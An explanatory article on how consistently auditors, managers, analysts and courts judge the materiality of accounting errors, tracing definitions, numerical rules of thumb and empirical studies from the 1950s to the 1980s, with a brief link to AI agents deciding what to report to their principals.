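# How Consistently Professionals Judge Materiality, and What This Means for AI

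## What a materiality judgment is and how its consistency is measured

In accounting and securities law, a fact or error is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor's decision. A company may leave immaterial facts out of its published accounts, and an auditor may approve accounts that contain immaterial misstatements (errors or omissions, intended or not). No law or accounting standard sets a general numerical threshold for materiality, so people have to judge it case by case. Since the 1950s, researchers have studied how auditors, managers, investors, judges and regulators make these judgments and measured how often they agree.

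Materiality is hard to judge because it means predicting how somebody else would react. An auditor who finds a $1.5 million error has to decide whether it would concern an investor whom the auditor will probably never meet. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, face the same problem when they decide what to tell their principal, the person or body they act for. An agent that closes a company's monthly books may find dozens of small mismatches. The principal will stop reading if the agent reports them all, but will act on bad figures if it omits one that matters. Developers also train and test AI models on human answers, so inconsistency among the humans is liable to end up in the models.

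### Legal and accounting definitions

American courts, regulators and auditors all work from the definition of materiality in the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries and placed five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. It then proposed to acquire the whole company in exchange for National shares and warrants (rights to buy National shares later at a fixed price). Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the document asking shareholders to approve the deal left out several facts. A court of appeals sided with Northway, reasoning that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

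The Supreme Court thought that bar too low. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that managers afraid of liability might bury shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information". The Court held that a missing fact is material if there is "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would ..." when choosing how to vote. It was enough for Northway to show that the fact would have carried real weight in a reasonable shareholder's thinking, or "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" on hand, even if it would not have changed anyone's vote. Regulators still worry about excess detail. *FRC issues guidance on applying materiality in corporate reporting* (Umesh, 2026) describes the UK's Financial Reporting Council urging companies to cut immaterial detail because it makes reports less clear.

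The test was hard to apply even in the leading case on materiality, where courts reading the same record disagreed about whether one of the omissions was obviously material. The omitted fact was that the investment bank that had called the terms fair valued the warrants at about $3.50 each, while the market price was $5.25. The court of appeals calculated that the lower value cut the premium for TSC's common shareholders from 22% to 2%, and it held the omission material beyond dispute. The companies answered that the premium was still 14% at early October prices, before news of the deal had lifted TSC's shares. The Supreme Court held that reasonable people could differ on the question, and that the "delicate assessments" involved belong to the jury or judge who tries the facts.

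The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting standards, chose slightly different words in 1980. Under its definition, an item is material if "it is probable that the judgment of a reasonable person" relying on the report would have been changed or influenced by the item. In 1999, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) quoted both wordings in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99*, usually called SAB 99, and judged them identical in substance. The accounting firm Weaver, however, points out in *What Makes an Audit Issue "Material"?* that the FASB's "probable" does not match the international definition or the one in general US auditing standards.

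The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) sets standards that companies follow in much of the world. Under its IFRS *Appendix B Application guidance*, information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it "could reasonably be expected to influence decisions" by the main users of the accounts, who are investors, lenders and other creditors. The older wording was "could influence". According to the IFRS Foundation's *Disclosure Initiative*, the IASB changed it in 2018 in response to concerns that "could" set the bar too low. The Supreme Court had made much the same complaint about "might".

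### Who judges, and when

Several people judge materiality in turn, all on behalf of the same reader of the accounts. According to *The Impact of Materiality* (Brennan and Gray, 2005), managers and auditors each choose a threshold at the start of the yearly cycle and treat items above that size as material. Managers use their threshold to prepare the accounts. Auditors use theirs to test the accounts, then decide whether to press for corrections. Managers are supposed to choose without consulting the auditors, since asking how large an error an auditor will tolerate comes close to shopping for an opinion.

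Auditors use materiality once to plan an audit and again to evaluate the results, and the two tasks feel quite different. Before testing, they set planning materiality, the threshold that determines how much testing they do. *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010), issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, requires this to be "a specified amount". A lower amount means more testing and a more expensive audit, though the auditors may also catch more errors. For individual accounts they set a smaller figure, the tolerable misstatement, because several smaller errors can together exceed the overall threshold and tests will miss some errors. The PCAOB acknowledges that auditors cannot ordinarily design tests to catch errors that are material only because of their nature, so planning is mostly arithmetic.

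When auditors evaluate misstatements under the PCAOB's *AS 2810* (2010), they list every one they find unless it is "clearly trivial", give managers the chance to correct them, and then judge whether those left uncorrected are material, individually and in total. An error that the auditor finds but allows to stand is called a waived adjustment. Auditors have to weigh circumstances as well as size, because a small illegal payment can be material if it could lead to a large liability. Deciding whether to list an error also takes judgment. According to Jha (2026), in *PCAOB issues guidance on auditors’ treatment of misstatements*, the PCAOB's staff advised in December 2026 that an error above a numerical cut-off may still be clearly trivial, depending on its size, nature and circumstances.

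When an error surfaces after financial statements are published, managers have to decide whether it requires a restatement, which is a correction of those statements. Regulators may challenge their decision. Courts judge last and with hindsight; the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 on a deal from 1969. Managers may soon have to make more materiality judgments. Thomson Reuters reported that in July 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, backed letting companies omit immaterial items even where a disclosure rule requires them.

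### Benchmarks and percentages

In practice, most people start by multiplying a benchmark, such as pre-tax income, revenue or total assets, by a customary percentage to get a threshold. The best-known rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax income, which is part of a custom of using 5% to 10% that predates the FASB's 1980 definition. In the guides that Brennan and Gray collected, the usual figures are 5% to 10% of income and 0.5% to 1.5% of revenue or total assets.

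Suppose an auditor finds a $1.5 million error at a company with pre-tax income of $20 million, revenue of $400 million and assets of $300 million.

| Benchmark | Amount | Percentage | Threshold | Error of $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-tax income | $20 million | 5% | $1 million | Material |
| Revenue | $400 million | 0.5% | $2 million | Immaterial |
| Total assets | $300 million | 1% | $3 million | Immaterial |

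The error is material on the first benchmark only. The percentages are also flexible. At 10% of income the threshold is $2 million, which is more than the error, and at 1.5% of revenue it is $6 million. Two auditors could both follow customary practice and still disagree about any error between $1 million and $6 million. Managers have the same latitude, and Acito, Burks and Johnson found in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* that they usually calculate materiality on more than one benchmark.

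Some firms avoid a flat percentage. Brennan and Gray describe a formula from the audit firm KPMG that raises the larger of an insurer's assets and premiums to the power of two-thirds and multiplies the result by 1.6. A client eight times as large gets a threshold only four times as large.

The choice of benchmark can determine whether an error is judged material. The energy company Enron reported a profit of $105 million for 1997 and later had to reduce it by $51 million, nearly half. The corrections included adjustments that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had proposed at the time and then waived as immaterial. Brennan and Gray set out the argument for waiving them. Enron had taken large one-off charges that year, so an auditor could measure the errors against the company's normal earnings, which were higher than its reported profit. The case is uncomfortable because many auditors adjust income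 for unusual events, usually for good reason.

Even the size of an error can depend on how the auditor measures it. Suppose a company books $10 million of its second-year sales in the first year, and $12 million of its third-year sales in the second. Second-year sales are then missing $10 million and include $12 million that belongs to the third year. An auditor who measures the net effect on the second year finds an error of $2 million, while one who measures the error remaining at the end of that year finds $12 million. Brennan and Gray reported that in 2005 auditors and regulators accepted both methods, and companies never disclosed which they had used.

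In SAB 99, the SEC's staff wrote that relying solely on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". They accepted the 5% rule of thumb only as a first step before considering all the circumstances.

Circumstances can easily change whether an error is material. An error of $900,000 at the company in the table falls below all three thresholds. It could still be material under the considerations that the SEC staff listed if it hid a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, kept the company within the terms of a loan, or let managers reach a bonus target. The staff also warned against assuming that a small misstatement is immaterial when managers made it on purpose. Managers who deliberately shift earnings by a small amount presumably think investors will care about it.

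### Consensus, stability, bias and accuracy

Studies of materiality measure different kinds of consistency. One is consensus, or agreement between judges on the same case. If ten auditors read the file on the $1.5 million error and nine call it material, consensus is high. Raw agreement can overstate consistency when most cases are easy or most answers are the same. For example, if two auditors each call a random 90% of errors immaterial, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). When judges give ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, researchers can correlate one judge's ratings with another's across many cases.

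Stability is how closely a judge's answer to a case agrees with their earlier answer to the same case. A researcher can test it by repeating a case within the same set or by presenting it again some weeks later. Low stability limits consensus. If random variation reduces the correlation between each auditor's first and second ratings to 0.8, the expected correlation between two auditors' ratings is at most 0.8, even if they hold identical views.

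Bias is a shared tendency to err in one direction. Ten auditors who are all anxious to keep a client may all let its error stand, and do the same a month later, and so score perfectly on consensus and stability. Researchers can look for bias without knowing the right answer by varying a detail that should be irrelevant. Bates, Ingram and Reckers did this in 1982 with 67 accountants who judged whether a company should disclose a lawsuit. According to Brennan and Gray's summary, the accountants set higher thresholds when the company did not rotate its auditors. The PCAOB similarly tells auditors to watch for managers who choose which errors to correct based on the effect on reported earnings.

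Accuracy is agreement with the right answer, and it is by far the hardest of the four to measure because no answer key exists. For *Auditors' Perspectives*, Frick, Potter and Davern (2023) gave 42 experienced auditors a deliberately ambiguous case. An invented maker of coffee machines had first reported wage and benefit costs of $257.3 million, then corrected the figure to $252.4 million. The change is 1.9% of the line, well under 5%, but costs the year before were $254.0 million, so the correction turns a rise into a fall. An auditor who goes by size will probably call the change immaterial, but one who goes by the trend may not.

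Share prices are the most tempting substitute for an answer key, but they are an unreliable one. Brennan and Gray cite Tabak and Dunbar, who argued in 2001 that material news should move the price, so researchers can measure materiality by comparing the move with ordinary fluctuations. The FASB had already considered market reaction and found it "too blunt an instrument to be depended on" by itself. Kinney, Burgstahler and Martin found in 2002 that small earnings surprises can set off disproportionately large price moves when a company's earnings are highly predictable. A waived adjustment also normally stays private, so the market cannot react to it.

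Court rulings are not much better as an answer key. There are few of them, they take a long time, and courts have to make the same guess about the same hypothetical investor as the professionals being checked. Legal scholars also disagree about who that investor is. Langevoort would have courts picture an ordinary investor instead of an idealised one, and Huang would have them allow for investors' moods. Polling experts would again measure only consensus. Agreement between auditors and managers is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the managers who prepare accounts used to be auditors.

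Some disagreement is also legitimate. A $1.5 million error matters more at a company close to breaking even than at one earning $20 million, so auditors who answer differently about different clients may both be right. Materiality also depends on who reads the accounts. A lender may care whether the company has kept to the terms of its loan, while a shareholder looks mainly at growth. For public bodies, IPSASB (2025), the board that sets international accounting standards for governments, names other readers: people who receive public services, people who provide the money, and the legislatures that represent both groups. A researcher who gives every participant the same file without saying who will read the accounts cannot tell whether participants disagree about the error or have different readers in mind.

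## 1954–1980: Surveys find a shared yardstick and different cut-offs

American accountants argued about materiality well before anyone measured it. The Securities Act of 1933 introduced compulsory audits for companies selling securities to the public, and auditors had to decide which problems to mention in their reports. According to 前山's *米国における会計および監査上の重要性概念の展開*, a Japanese history of the American debate, the first article on materiality in the *Journal of Accountancy* probably appeared in October 1941. In it, Cranstoun accepted that accountants would inevitably judge materiality differently, but still wanted some guideline.

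### Woolsey's area of doubt

Samuel Woolsey, a doctoral student at the University of Texas, tried to supply one in 1954. Hines (1979), in *An Investigation of the Materiality Decisions of Financial Statement Preparers*, describes the ten cases Woolsey wrote, on matters such as an earthquake loss, a long-term lease and the omission of a branch from an audit. Each case came with the accounting rules of the day and six sets of figures. Respondents decided whether the item was material and named the comparison that mattered most to them, such as its size relative to current net income (profit after tax), average net income or current liabilities. They included auditors, analysts, investment bankers and controllers (the managers who run a company's accounts). Vance (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Empirical Materiality Studies*, counts 69 participants in one set of Woolsey's 1954 results and 117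 in another.

In every case one comparison was the most popular, but respondents disagreed on how large the item had to be to count as material. Woolsey therefore proposed an "area of doubt", such as 6% to 16% of current net income. Anything smaller would be immaterial, anything larger would be material, and accountants would use their judgment in between. If the company with pre-tax income of $20 million and a $1.5 million error keeps $15 million after tax, its area of doubt runs from $900,000 to $2.4 million, so accountants would have to judge whether the error is material.

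Woolsey also suggested adjustments for circumstances. In one of his cases, a company wrongly recorded expenses as assets. Respondents mostly compared the error with the book value of the company's fixed assets, and Woolsey put the area of doubt at 5% to 9% of that value. If the error was deliberate, he multiplied both figures by 0.4, which gives 2% to 3.6%. A 4% error would therefore be immaterial if it was accidental but material if it was deliberate, so two accountants who accepted the guideline could still give opposite answers if they disagreed about the managers' motives.

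Hines points out that Woolsey did not choose respondents at random and that he set the brackets by his own judgment. A bigger problem is that materiality is defined by how an investor would react, but Woolsey mostly asked people who prepare, check or teach accounts. Only 27 of the 503 questionnaires he first sent out went to people who use accounts to invest.

Two later researchers proposed narrower areas of doubt. Edwin Waters discussed 38 real cases with managers and partners at 15 audit firms, all involving small businesses, and settled on 5% to 8% of normal net income. In 1973 Jack Dyer revised Woolsey's questionnaire and gave it to public accountants only. Dyer put the area of doubt at 7.7% to 10% of net income for a patent lawsuit that the company had a one-in-ten chance of losing. He used confidence intervals to find these limits. A confidence interval around an average shrinks as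 more people answer, however much they disagree, so Dyer's narrow range is weak evidence of consensus.

### What companies and auditors did in practice

Respondents face no consequences for their answers to a questionnaire, so other researchers looked at published accounts. Leopold Bernstein wrote in 1967 about extraordinary items, which are gains and losses outside a company's usual operations. Under the rules he examined, a company normally had to include every gain and loss in net income. It could enter an item directly in retained earnings, its accumulated profits, only if the item was material relative to net income and clearly unrelated to ordinary business. A judgment about materiality could therefore determine whether a loss reduced the year's reported profit.

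Companies in similar financial positions treated these items differently, so an item's size relative to income did little to explain its treatment. Whether the item was a gain or a loss explained more. Companies showed 65% of the gains on the income statement but put 77% of the losses in retained earnings. Gains and losses may have differed in other ways, but managers who wanted to report higher profits would have produced much the same pattern. Bernstein wanted a fixed threshold between 10% and 15% of net income.

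Frederick Neumann studied two changes of accounting method, in 1954 and 1964, using random samples of America's 500 largest industrial companies. He checked other sources for companies that had made a change without disclosing it, presumably because somebody had judged it immaterial. He found that neither companies nor their auditors applied a uniform percentage of net income, and he blamed the lack of a more specific definition of materiality.

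Frishkoff (1970), in *An empirical investigation of the concept of materiality in accounting*, looked instead at audit opinions. An auditor who considered a change of accounting method material was supposed to qualify the opinion by adding a stated exception. Frishkoff went through more than 2,200 annual reports for 1963 and found 190 that contained a change of method and enough data to analyse. Auditors had qualified their opinions on 130 of these reports but not on the other 60. He then searched seventeen candidate facts for those that best separated the two groups.

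The size of the change relative to net income was the best single predictor, but a poor one. Steinbart (1984), in *The Construction of an Expert System to Make Materiality Judgments*, reports that it classified opinions only slightly better than chance. Adding the client's size and the nature of the change raised the accuracy to 91%. Hines reports a worse result for the income effect alone, which misclassified 55% of the opinions. The 91% is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing "qualified" every time would have classified about 68% of the opinions correctly. A model built by picking three facts out of seventeen also tends to fit the reports it was built on better than new ones.

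Frishkoff concluded that if auditors had considered only the effect on income, they had "no discernible or even remotely uniform notion of materiality". The better model suggests that they were fairly consistent on some other basis, though not necessarily one that mattered to investors. Auditors were less likely to qualify the opinion when the client's net worth exceeded $150 million. Frishkoff thought that a change of method might matter less at a solid, well-known company, or that audit firms might be reluctant to offend clients who paid large fees. If the reason was fees, auditors were predictable because they shared a bias.

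### How readers and professionals set thresholds

In 1970 Rose, Beaver, Becker and Sorter tried to measure directly how readers respond to accounting figures. They borrowed the Weber–Fechner law from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli. They used the form ΔI/I = k, which means that the smallest change a person notices (ΔI) is a constant fraction (k) of the starting level (I). For example, a person who needs an extra 2 grams to notice a change in a 100-gram weight would need an extra 20 grams with a one-kilogram weight.

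The researchers showed MBA students 66 slides, each comparing two years of a company's figures. Hines reports 121 students, while Vance reports 100 people and 121 decisions. The slides paired earnings per share of $2.50 with figures from $2.00 to $3.00, while two other ratios barely changed. Students judged whether the share should now sell for essentially more, the same or less. The researchers set the threshold at the change in earnings per share that led half of the students to expect a different price. This was between 6.6% and 7.0%, or about 17 cents.

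That method guarantees disagreement at the threshold, where about half of the students still saw no difference large enough to justify a new price. If, as Hines reports, every comparison involved $2.50, the study also cannot confirm the law, because the researchers would have needed other starting figures to show that the percentage stays constant. The students had no money at stake, which makes them imperfect stand-ins for investors, and the researchers planned to repeat the work with accountants and analysts.

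James Pattillo ran the largest survey of the period for the Financial Executives Research Foundation and published the results in 1975 and 1976. Hines reports 700 participants, Steinbart more than 700 and Vance 684. The participants judged realistic cases about accounting changes, unusual items and contingencies (possible gains or losses that depend on a future event, such as a court ruling). The table applies each group's average threshold to a company with net income of $15 million.

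| Group | Average threshold, % of net income | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Certified public accountants | 4.8% | $720,000 |
| Financial analysts | 4.9% | $735,000 |
| Accounting professors | 5.0% | $750,000 |
| Bankers | 5.3% | $795,000 |
| Financial executives, smaller companies | 5.8% | $870,000 |
| Financial executives, large companies | 6.2% | $930,000 |

Financial executives set the highest thresholds, perhaps because they prepare accounts and a high threshold gives them more freedom. The averages are nevertheless close, but groups can have the same average even if their members disagree widely. Hines notes a "great divergence" among the analysts and other users in this survey. Larry Lookabill, who reviewed Pattillo's book in 1977, also objected that it contained no statistical analysis and drew its conclusions from loose comparisons of group averages.

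Pattillo found that participants generally started from 5% to 10% of net income and then adjusted for circumstances. According to Steinbart, every group ranked the nature of the item as the most important influence on its judgments. Participants also gave weight to the item's absolute size and its effect on the earnings trend. They set lower thresholds when the facts about a company were unfavourable and higher ones when they were favourable. The usual percentages did not work for companies close to breaking even, where 5% of income may be a trivial sum. Pattillo concluded that no single criterion would suit every situation.

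### How people with the same benchmark disagree

Suppose 100 auditors all judge errors as a percentage of net income, and their thresholds are spread evenly between 5% and 10%. They will all call an error of 3% immaterial and an error of 12% material. At 6%, 20 of them will call the error material and 80 will not, so two auditors picked at random will agree about 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²). At 7.5%, the group splits evenly and two auditors will agree about half the time. A researcher could therefore report almost any level of consensus above one half, depending on the sizes of the errors in the cases.

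Every auditor in this example applies a clear rule and would give the same answer next month. Real auditors also have to judge the circumstances, such as whether the 4% error was deliberate. They may disagree about whether to use reported or normal income, as in the Enron case.

Attitudes to risk are another source of disagreement. Lauren Newton tested 19 accountants, first with a gamble and then with cases about an uncertain lawsuit and a fall in the value of investments. Hines says Newton confirmed that accountants are risk-averse, but Steinbart reports a split of 55% risk-averse and 34% risk-seeking. Accountants who agree on the size and probability of a possible loss may still disagree about whether to mention it.

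People may not use the benchmark at all for some items. Hines sent questionnaires about illegal political contributions and bribes to financial managers, audit partners and financial analysts, 300 of each. For each of 31 situations, respondents could choose to disclose the payment always, never, or only above a percentage of income or a dollar amount. The three groups differed significantly on 27 of the situations. Auditors and managers mostly agreed, except about bribes paid to other businesses, but both differed from the analysts. By contrast, the average thresholds of auditors and analysts had been almost identical in Pattillo's more ordinary cases.

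Hines also found that people within a group often gave the same circumstance different weight from one type of payment to another. He had expected a secret fund, for example, to matter about as much whether the money went to a politician or to a customer. It often did not, so he could not draw a general rule about secret funds from the answers.

### The FASB asks for criteria, then declines to set them

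The FASB took up materiality soon after it began work in the 1970s, and in March 1975 it published a discussion memorandum to invite comment before writing a standard. Brennan and Gray quote the FASB as considering materiality "crucial" to producing economical, timely and concise accounts. The board also cited a general belief that managers, auditors and investors viewed materiality differently. Nobody knew enough about how investors made decisions to tell whether managers and auditors were meeting investors' needs. Some people also suspected companies of using materiality to excuse improper practices, and the FASB thought all these problems had contributed to a "credibility crisis" in financial reporting.

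Bodies representing managers, auditors and analysts all asked for a numerical guideline. *Some Thoughts on Materiality* (Stringer, 1982) reprints parts of their replies. The Financial Executives Institute wanted 5% of net income as a starting point. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wanted auditors to presume that an item was material at 5% of income from continuing operations, using average income after an unusually poor year. The Financial Analysts Federation suggested 5% of net income or 20% of the *change* in net income, but never less than 2% of the three-year average.

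These proposals share the 5% figure but can still give different answers. Suppose net income rises from $13 million to $14 million and then to $15 million. The executives' threshold is $750,000. Under the analysts' proposal, 20% of the latest change is $200,000, so the minimum of $280,000 applies instead. A $300,000 error is therefore material under the analysts' proposal but well below the executives' threshold. The accountants had considered a test based on trends but rejected it because normal growth varies so much between companies.

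Stringer, a retired partner of the audit firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, had also tried to derive a threshold from share prices. He compared the earnings and share prices of 100 companies over the 15 years to 1972. Once he allowed for other influences, earnings per share helped explain the price at only 45 of them. At those companies, a 1% change in earnings went with a price change of about 1.02% on average. To be almost certain of the effect, Stringer subtracted three standard errors, which left 0.5%. He then estimated that selling one share and buying another cost an investor at least 3.2% of the money involved. Earnings would have to change by 6.4% (3.2 divided by 0.5) before the effect on the price was almost certain to cover that cost.

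The result is close to the customary 5%, but it depends heavily on the inputs. The threshold falls to 3.1% if the model uses the average price response instead of the cautious one. Stringer acknowledged that if trading cost nothing, any change in earnings could be material. He presented the model as a way to approach the question analytically, not as conclusive.

In 1980 the FASB decided against setting general criteria for materiality. Steinbart quotes its reason, which was that no standard could account for "all the considerations that enter into an experienced human judgment". Stringer complained that "the mountain labored and brought forth a mouse". The FASB had indicated that only a minority of those who replied supported numerical guidelines. Stringer thought it strange to count replies that way when the main bodies for managers, auditors and analysts had all asked for such guidelines.

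The surveys give considerable support to the FASB's case against a general rule. Participants cared most about the nature of an item, which a percentage doesn't reflect, and the usual percentages didn't work for companies near break-even. The FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018) still maintains that only people who understand a company's circumstances can judge materiality properly. A general rule would replace their specific judgments with a collective one, and the FASB sees no reason to think the collective judgment is always better. Managers would also learn from a published threshold how large an error they could probably get away with.

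These are good arguments against a rule that settles every case, but they are less persuasive against the starting point the three bodies requested, which left room for judgment. Under the accountants' proposal, for example, auditors were to choose another benchmark when 5% of income gave an absurdly low figure. Stringer warned that without official guidance, courts would set the standards one lawsuit at a time and after the event, while everyday judgments that never reached a court would get no guidance. Managers and auditors had an interest in an official threshold because it would help them defend themselves in court. But Bernstein, who had studied published accounts, and Hines, who had surveyed all three groups, also wanted guidelines.

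The FASB also had little evidence that experienced judgment was reliable enough to go without a numerical threshold. The surveys had compared people with one another, not with their own earlier answers, and had found plenty of disagreement. Averaging many judgments cancels out much of the random variation in individual ones, which is a reason to expect a collective threshold to handle routine errors better than individual judgment does. The case for individual judgment is stronger when the item is a bribe or the company is barely breaking even. A 5% presumption that auditors could depart from would have made some use of both the collective threshold and individual judgment.

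## 1974–1988: Statistical models of individual judges

The survey researchers could see that people disagreed about materiality but could rarely tell why. Two auditors who give different answers may have different thresholds, weigh the circumstances differently, or just be inconsistent. From 1974, researchers tried to separate these causes with policy capturing, a method that uses a judge's answers to many cases to infer how much weight the judge gives each fact. The Brunswik Society (2022) traces the term to Christal and Bottenberg and to research connected with Lackland Air Force Base in the early 1960s.

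### How policy capturing works

A researcher first chooses the facts that might matter and gives each a few possible values. Mao (2014), in *Experimental Methods of Materiality Judgment on Auditor's Experience and Performance*, adapted a 1984 American study's case of a company that had set aside too little for unpaid customer bills. Correcting the shortfall would cut the year's profit by either 2.7% or 7.3%, and would either break a three-year rise in earnings per share or leave it intact. Six other facts, such as whether the company's internal controls were complete, also had two possible values each. Eight facts with two values each make 2⁸ = 256 possible cases, far too many for anyone to judge attentively, so Mao used 16.

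Each participant then judges every case, either by rating it on a scale or by calling the item material or immaterial. The researcher fits a regression to the answers, which is an equation that predicts the rating from the facts:

rating = a + b₁ × (size of the error) + b₂ × (1 if deliberate, 0 if not) + …

Each weight *b* is how many points the rating changes when that fact changes by one unit and the others stay the same. The constant *a* reflects how strict the judge is overall. Researchers can also ask participants to divide 100 points among the facts according to how much each one influenced them. They call the match between these points and the fitted weights "self-insight".

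The facts should vary independently. Large companies usually have both high income and large assets, and if every company in the cases did, the regression could not show which of the two a judge was using. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends the raw weight *b* as the measure of importance, because it should not depend on how the facts are correlated. Other measures depend more on the choice of cases. For example, if all the errors in a set were between 4% and 6% of income, size would explain little of the variation in the answers, even for a judge who cared a lot about it.

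A small set of cases also forces the researcher to keep the equation simple. Eight facts form 28 pairs, and 16 answers are too few to show which pairs matter in combination, for example, whether a broken earnings trend worries an auditor more when internal controls are weak. Researchers usually assumed that the effects of the facts add up.

### Identical weights, different cut-offs

Suppose two auditors rate errors from 0 to 100 and treat an error as material if they rate it at least 50. Both add 10 points for each 1% of income the error represents. The first starts from 0 and reaches 50 when the error is 5% of income. The second starts from −30 and reaches 50 at 8%.

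| Error, % of income | First auditor's rating | Second auditor's rating | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30, immaterial | 0, immaterial | Yes |
| 4% | 40, immaterial | 10, immaterial | Yes |
| 6% | 60, material | 30, immaterial | No |
| 7% | 70, material | 40, immaterial | No |
| 9% | 90, material | 60, material | Yes |
| 10% | 100, material | 70, material | Yes |

The two sets of ratings have a correlation of exactly 1. Correlation measures whether ratings rise and fall together, so it ignores the constant gap of 30 points. The auditors also rank the errors identically. Yet they disagree about whether errors from 5% up to 8% of income are material. At the company with pre-tax income of $20 million, that range is $1 million up to $1.6 million, which includes the $1.5 million error.

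The two auditors' thresholds still differ when they consider more facts. If both add 20 points for a deliberate error, their thresholds for deliberate errors fall to 3% and 6%. Their weights are all still identical, but they now also disagree about a deliberate error of 4%.

A high correlation can therefore hide the disagreement that matters most to readers of the accounts, who will see a corrected figure from one auditor and an uncorrected figure from the other. But it does show that the two auditors differ only in strictness. An official threshold, which the FASB declined to set, would remove that disagreement, but it would do much less to reduce disagreement between auditors who weigh the facts differently.

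### The facts that predicted the answers

Boatsman and Robertson (1974) gave 30 invented cases to 18 partners in national audit firms and 15 securities analysts. Each case involved a gain or loss on a long-term asset, a change of accounting method, or an uncertainty about the future. The researchers based the figures on 103 real situations, which should have kept the mix of cases fairly realistic. Participants decided whether each item needed no separate disclosure, a footnote, or its own line in the accounts.

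A rule that treated anything above 4% of net income as material matched 65% of the answers. Hines reports that its errors tended towards too little disclosure, as participants often wanted to disclose items below 4%. Adding the nature of the item and the level of risk in the audit raised the accuracy to 84%, and Steinbart attributes most of the improvement to the item's nature. When the model also had to predict whether a material item belonged in a footnote or on its own line, accuracy fell to 63% (625 of the 990 answers).

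Size relative to net income accounted for 73% of the three-category model's predictive power, the nature of the item for 24% and risk for 2%. The other five facts, which included the item's absolute size and whether it might reverse the earnings trend, added almost nothing. Pattillo's participants, by contrast, had ranked the nature of the item first and said they also gave weight to absolute size and the trend. This difference suggests that people overstate how many things they consider. However, the results are not strictly comparable, because the 1974 cases included only three kinds of item and none as provocative as a bribe.

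Boatsman and Robertson fitted one model to all the participants, so its accuracy also implies a minimum level of agreement among them. If a single set of predictions matches 84% of all the answers, two participants picked at random must agree at least about 72% of the time, with agreement lowest when the dissenting 16% is spread evenly across the cases. A group model cannot show whether the dissenters had different policies or were merely inconsistent.

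Earlier researchers had found that thresholds explained some of the disagreement among auditors. In *Modeling the Materiality Judgments of Audit Partners* (1976), Moriarity and Barron looked for other causes using conjoint measurement, which uses the order in which a person ranks cases to infer how that person combines the facts. The partners differed in two ways that a common threshold would not remove. First, their models took different forms. One auditor might add up the effects of several facts, for instance, while another considers the trend only when the item is already large. Second, they scaled the facts differently. An increase from 2% to 4% of income may matter as much to one auditor as an increase from 8% to 10%, but far more to another.

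In a 1979 study described by Steinbart, Moriarity and Barron had five partners of one large audit firm set planning materiality for 30 invented companies. They varied the companies' net income, total assets, debt-to-equity ratio, number of shares and earnings trend. Net income had the most influence on four of the partners. The fifth relied most on total assets, then on the earnings trend.

That one exception could have large consequences. At the company with pre-tax income of $20 million, the customary threshold based on total assets is three times the one based on income. A client of this firm might therefore get a much less thorough audit from one partner than from the other four. Sensibly, all five partners gave income less weight as it approached zero.

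Other researchers in these years also found that an item's size relative to net income mattered most, but they differed on what came second. Firth found in 1979 that company size mattered too, while Messier found that the earnings trend had an effect.

### Uncertain losses and attitudes to risk

Many of the items that auditors judge are possible losses, so their likelihood matters as well as their size. Suppose the company with income of $20 million has a 20% chance of losing a $4 million lawsuit. The average loss is $800,000, which is below a threshold of $1 million, but losing the lawsuit would cost four times the threshold. An auditor who considers only the average loss could leave the lawsuit out, but a risk-averse auditor would probably want to disclose it.

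Newton's 1977 study of 19 accountants showed that the degree of uncertainty affected their materiality judgments. Bernardi and Arnold, in *The Influence of Client Integrity and Competence and Auditor Characteristics*, report that the accountants moved between strict, normal and low thresholds to deal with risk. They also report that 55.3% of participants were risk-averse. That cannot be a proportion of 19 people, but 21 out of 38 rounds to 55.3%. Newton may have classified each accountant twice, in which case some could have been risk-averse in one case and risk-seeking in the other.

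Auditors also disagree about what they stand to lose. Ward asked auditors in 1976 about the consequences of failing to find an error, and their answers varied widely, especially for errors that reduced net income. An auditor who expects a lawsuit over a missed error has a reason, unrelated to investors' needs, to set a low threshold. Krogstad, Ettenson and Shanteau suspected in 1984 that partners' judgments partly reflected their own stake in the firm's business risk.

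### Consensus and stability coefficients

By the 1980s, researchers were measuring stability as well as consensus. Mao reports average correlations from two American studies and a later experiment with 129 Chinese auditors.

| Study | Consensus | Stability | Self-insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messier (1983), United States | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Krogstad, Ettenson and Shanteau (1984), United States | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
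| Mao (2014), China | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The American auditors were more consistent with themselves than with each other. In Messier's study, stability was 0.90, so random variation accounts for about 10% of the variance in a typical auditor's ratings. Without that variation, two auditors' ratings would correlate at roughly 0.84 (the consensus of 0.76 divided by 0.90). They would still differ because the auditors weighed the facts differently. These lasting differences account for about 14% of the variance, somewhat more than the random variation. Any differences in strictness would add to the disagreement, because correlations don't measure them.

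Correlations of this size still allow many conflicting decisions. Suppose the ratings follow a bell curve and every auditor calls the more serious half of the cases material. The probability that two sets of answers match is then ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. Two auditors with a correlation of 0.76 would agree on about 77% of the cases, compared with 50% by chance. One auditor with a stability of 0.90 who judged the same cases twice would reverse about 14% of the decisions, presumably mostly in cases close to the threshold.

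The Chinese figures are much lower but also less reliable. Mao measured stability by repeating only four cases, and a correlation based on four pairs of ratings varies widely by chance. Individual scores ranged from −0.79 to 1.00. The tables also conflict. Average stability is 0.64 for all the auditors but 0.56 and 0.51 for the two groups into which Mao divided them, and an overall average cannot be higher than both group averages. The American coefficients deserve some caution too, since they come from the same paper.

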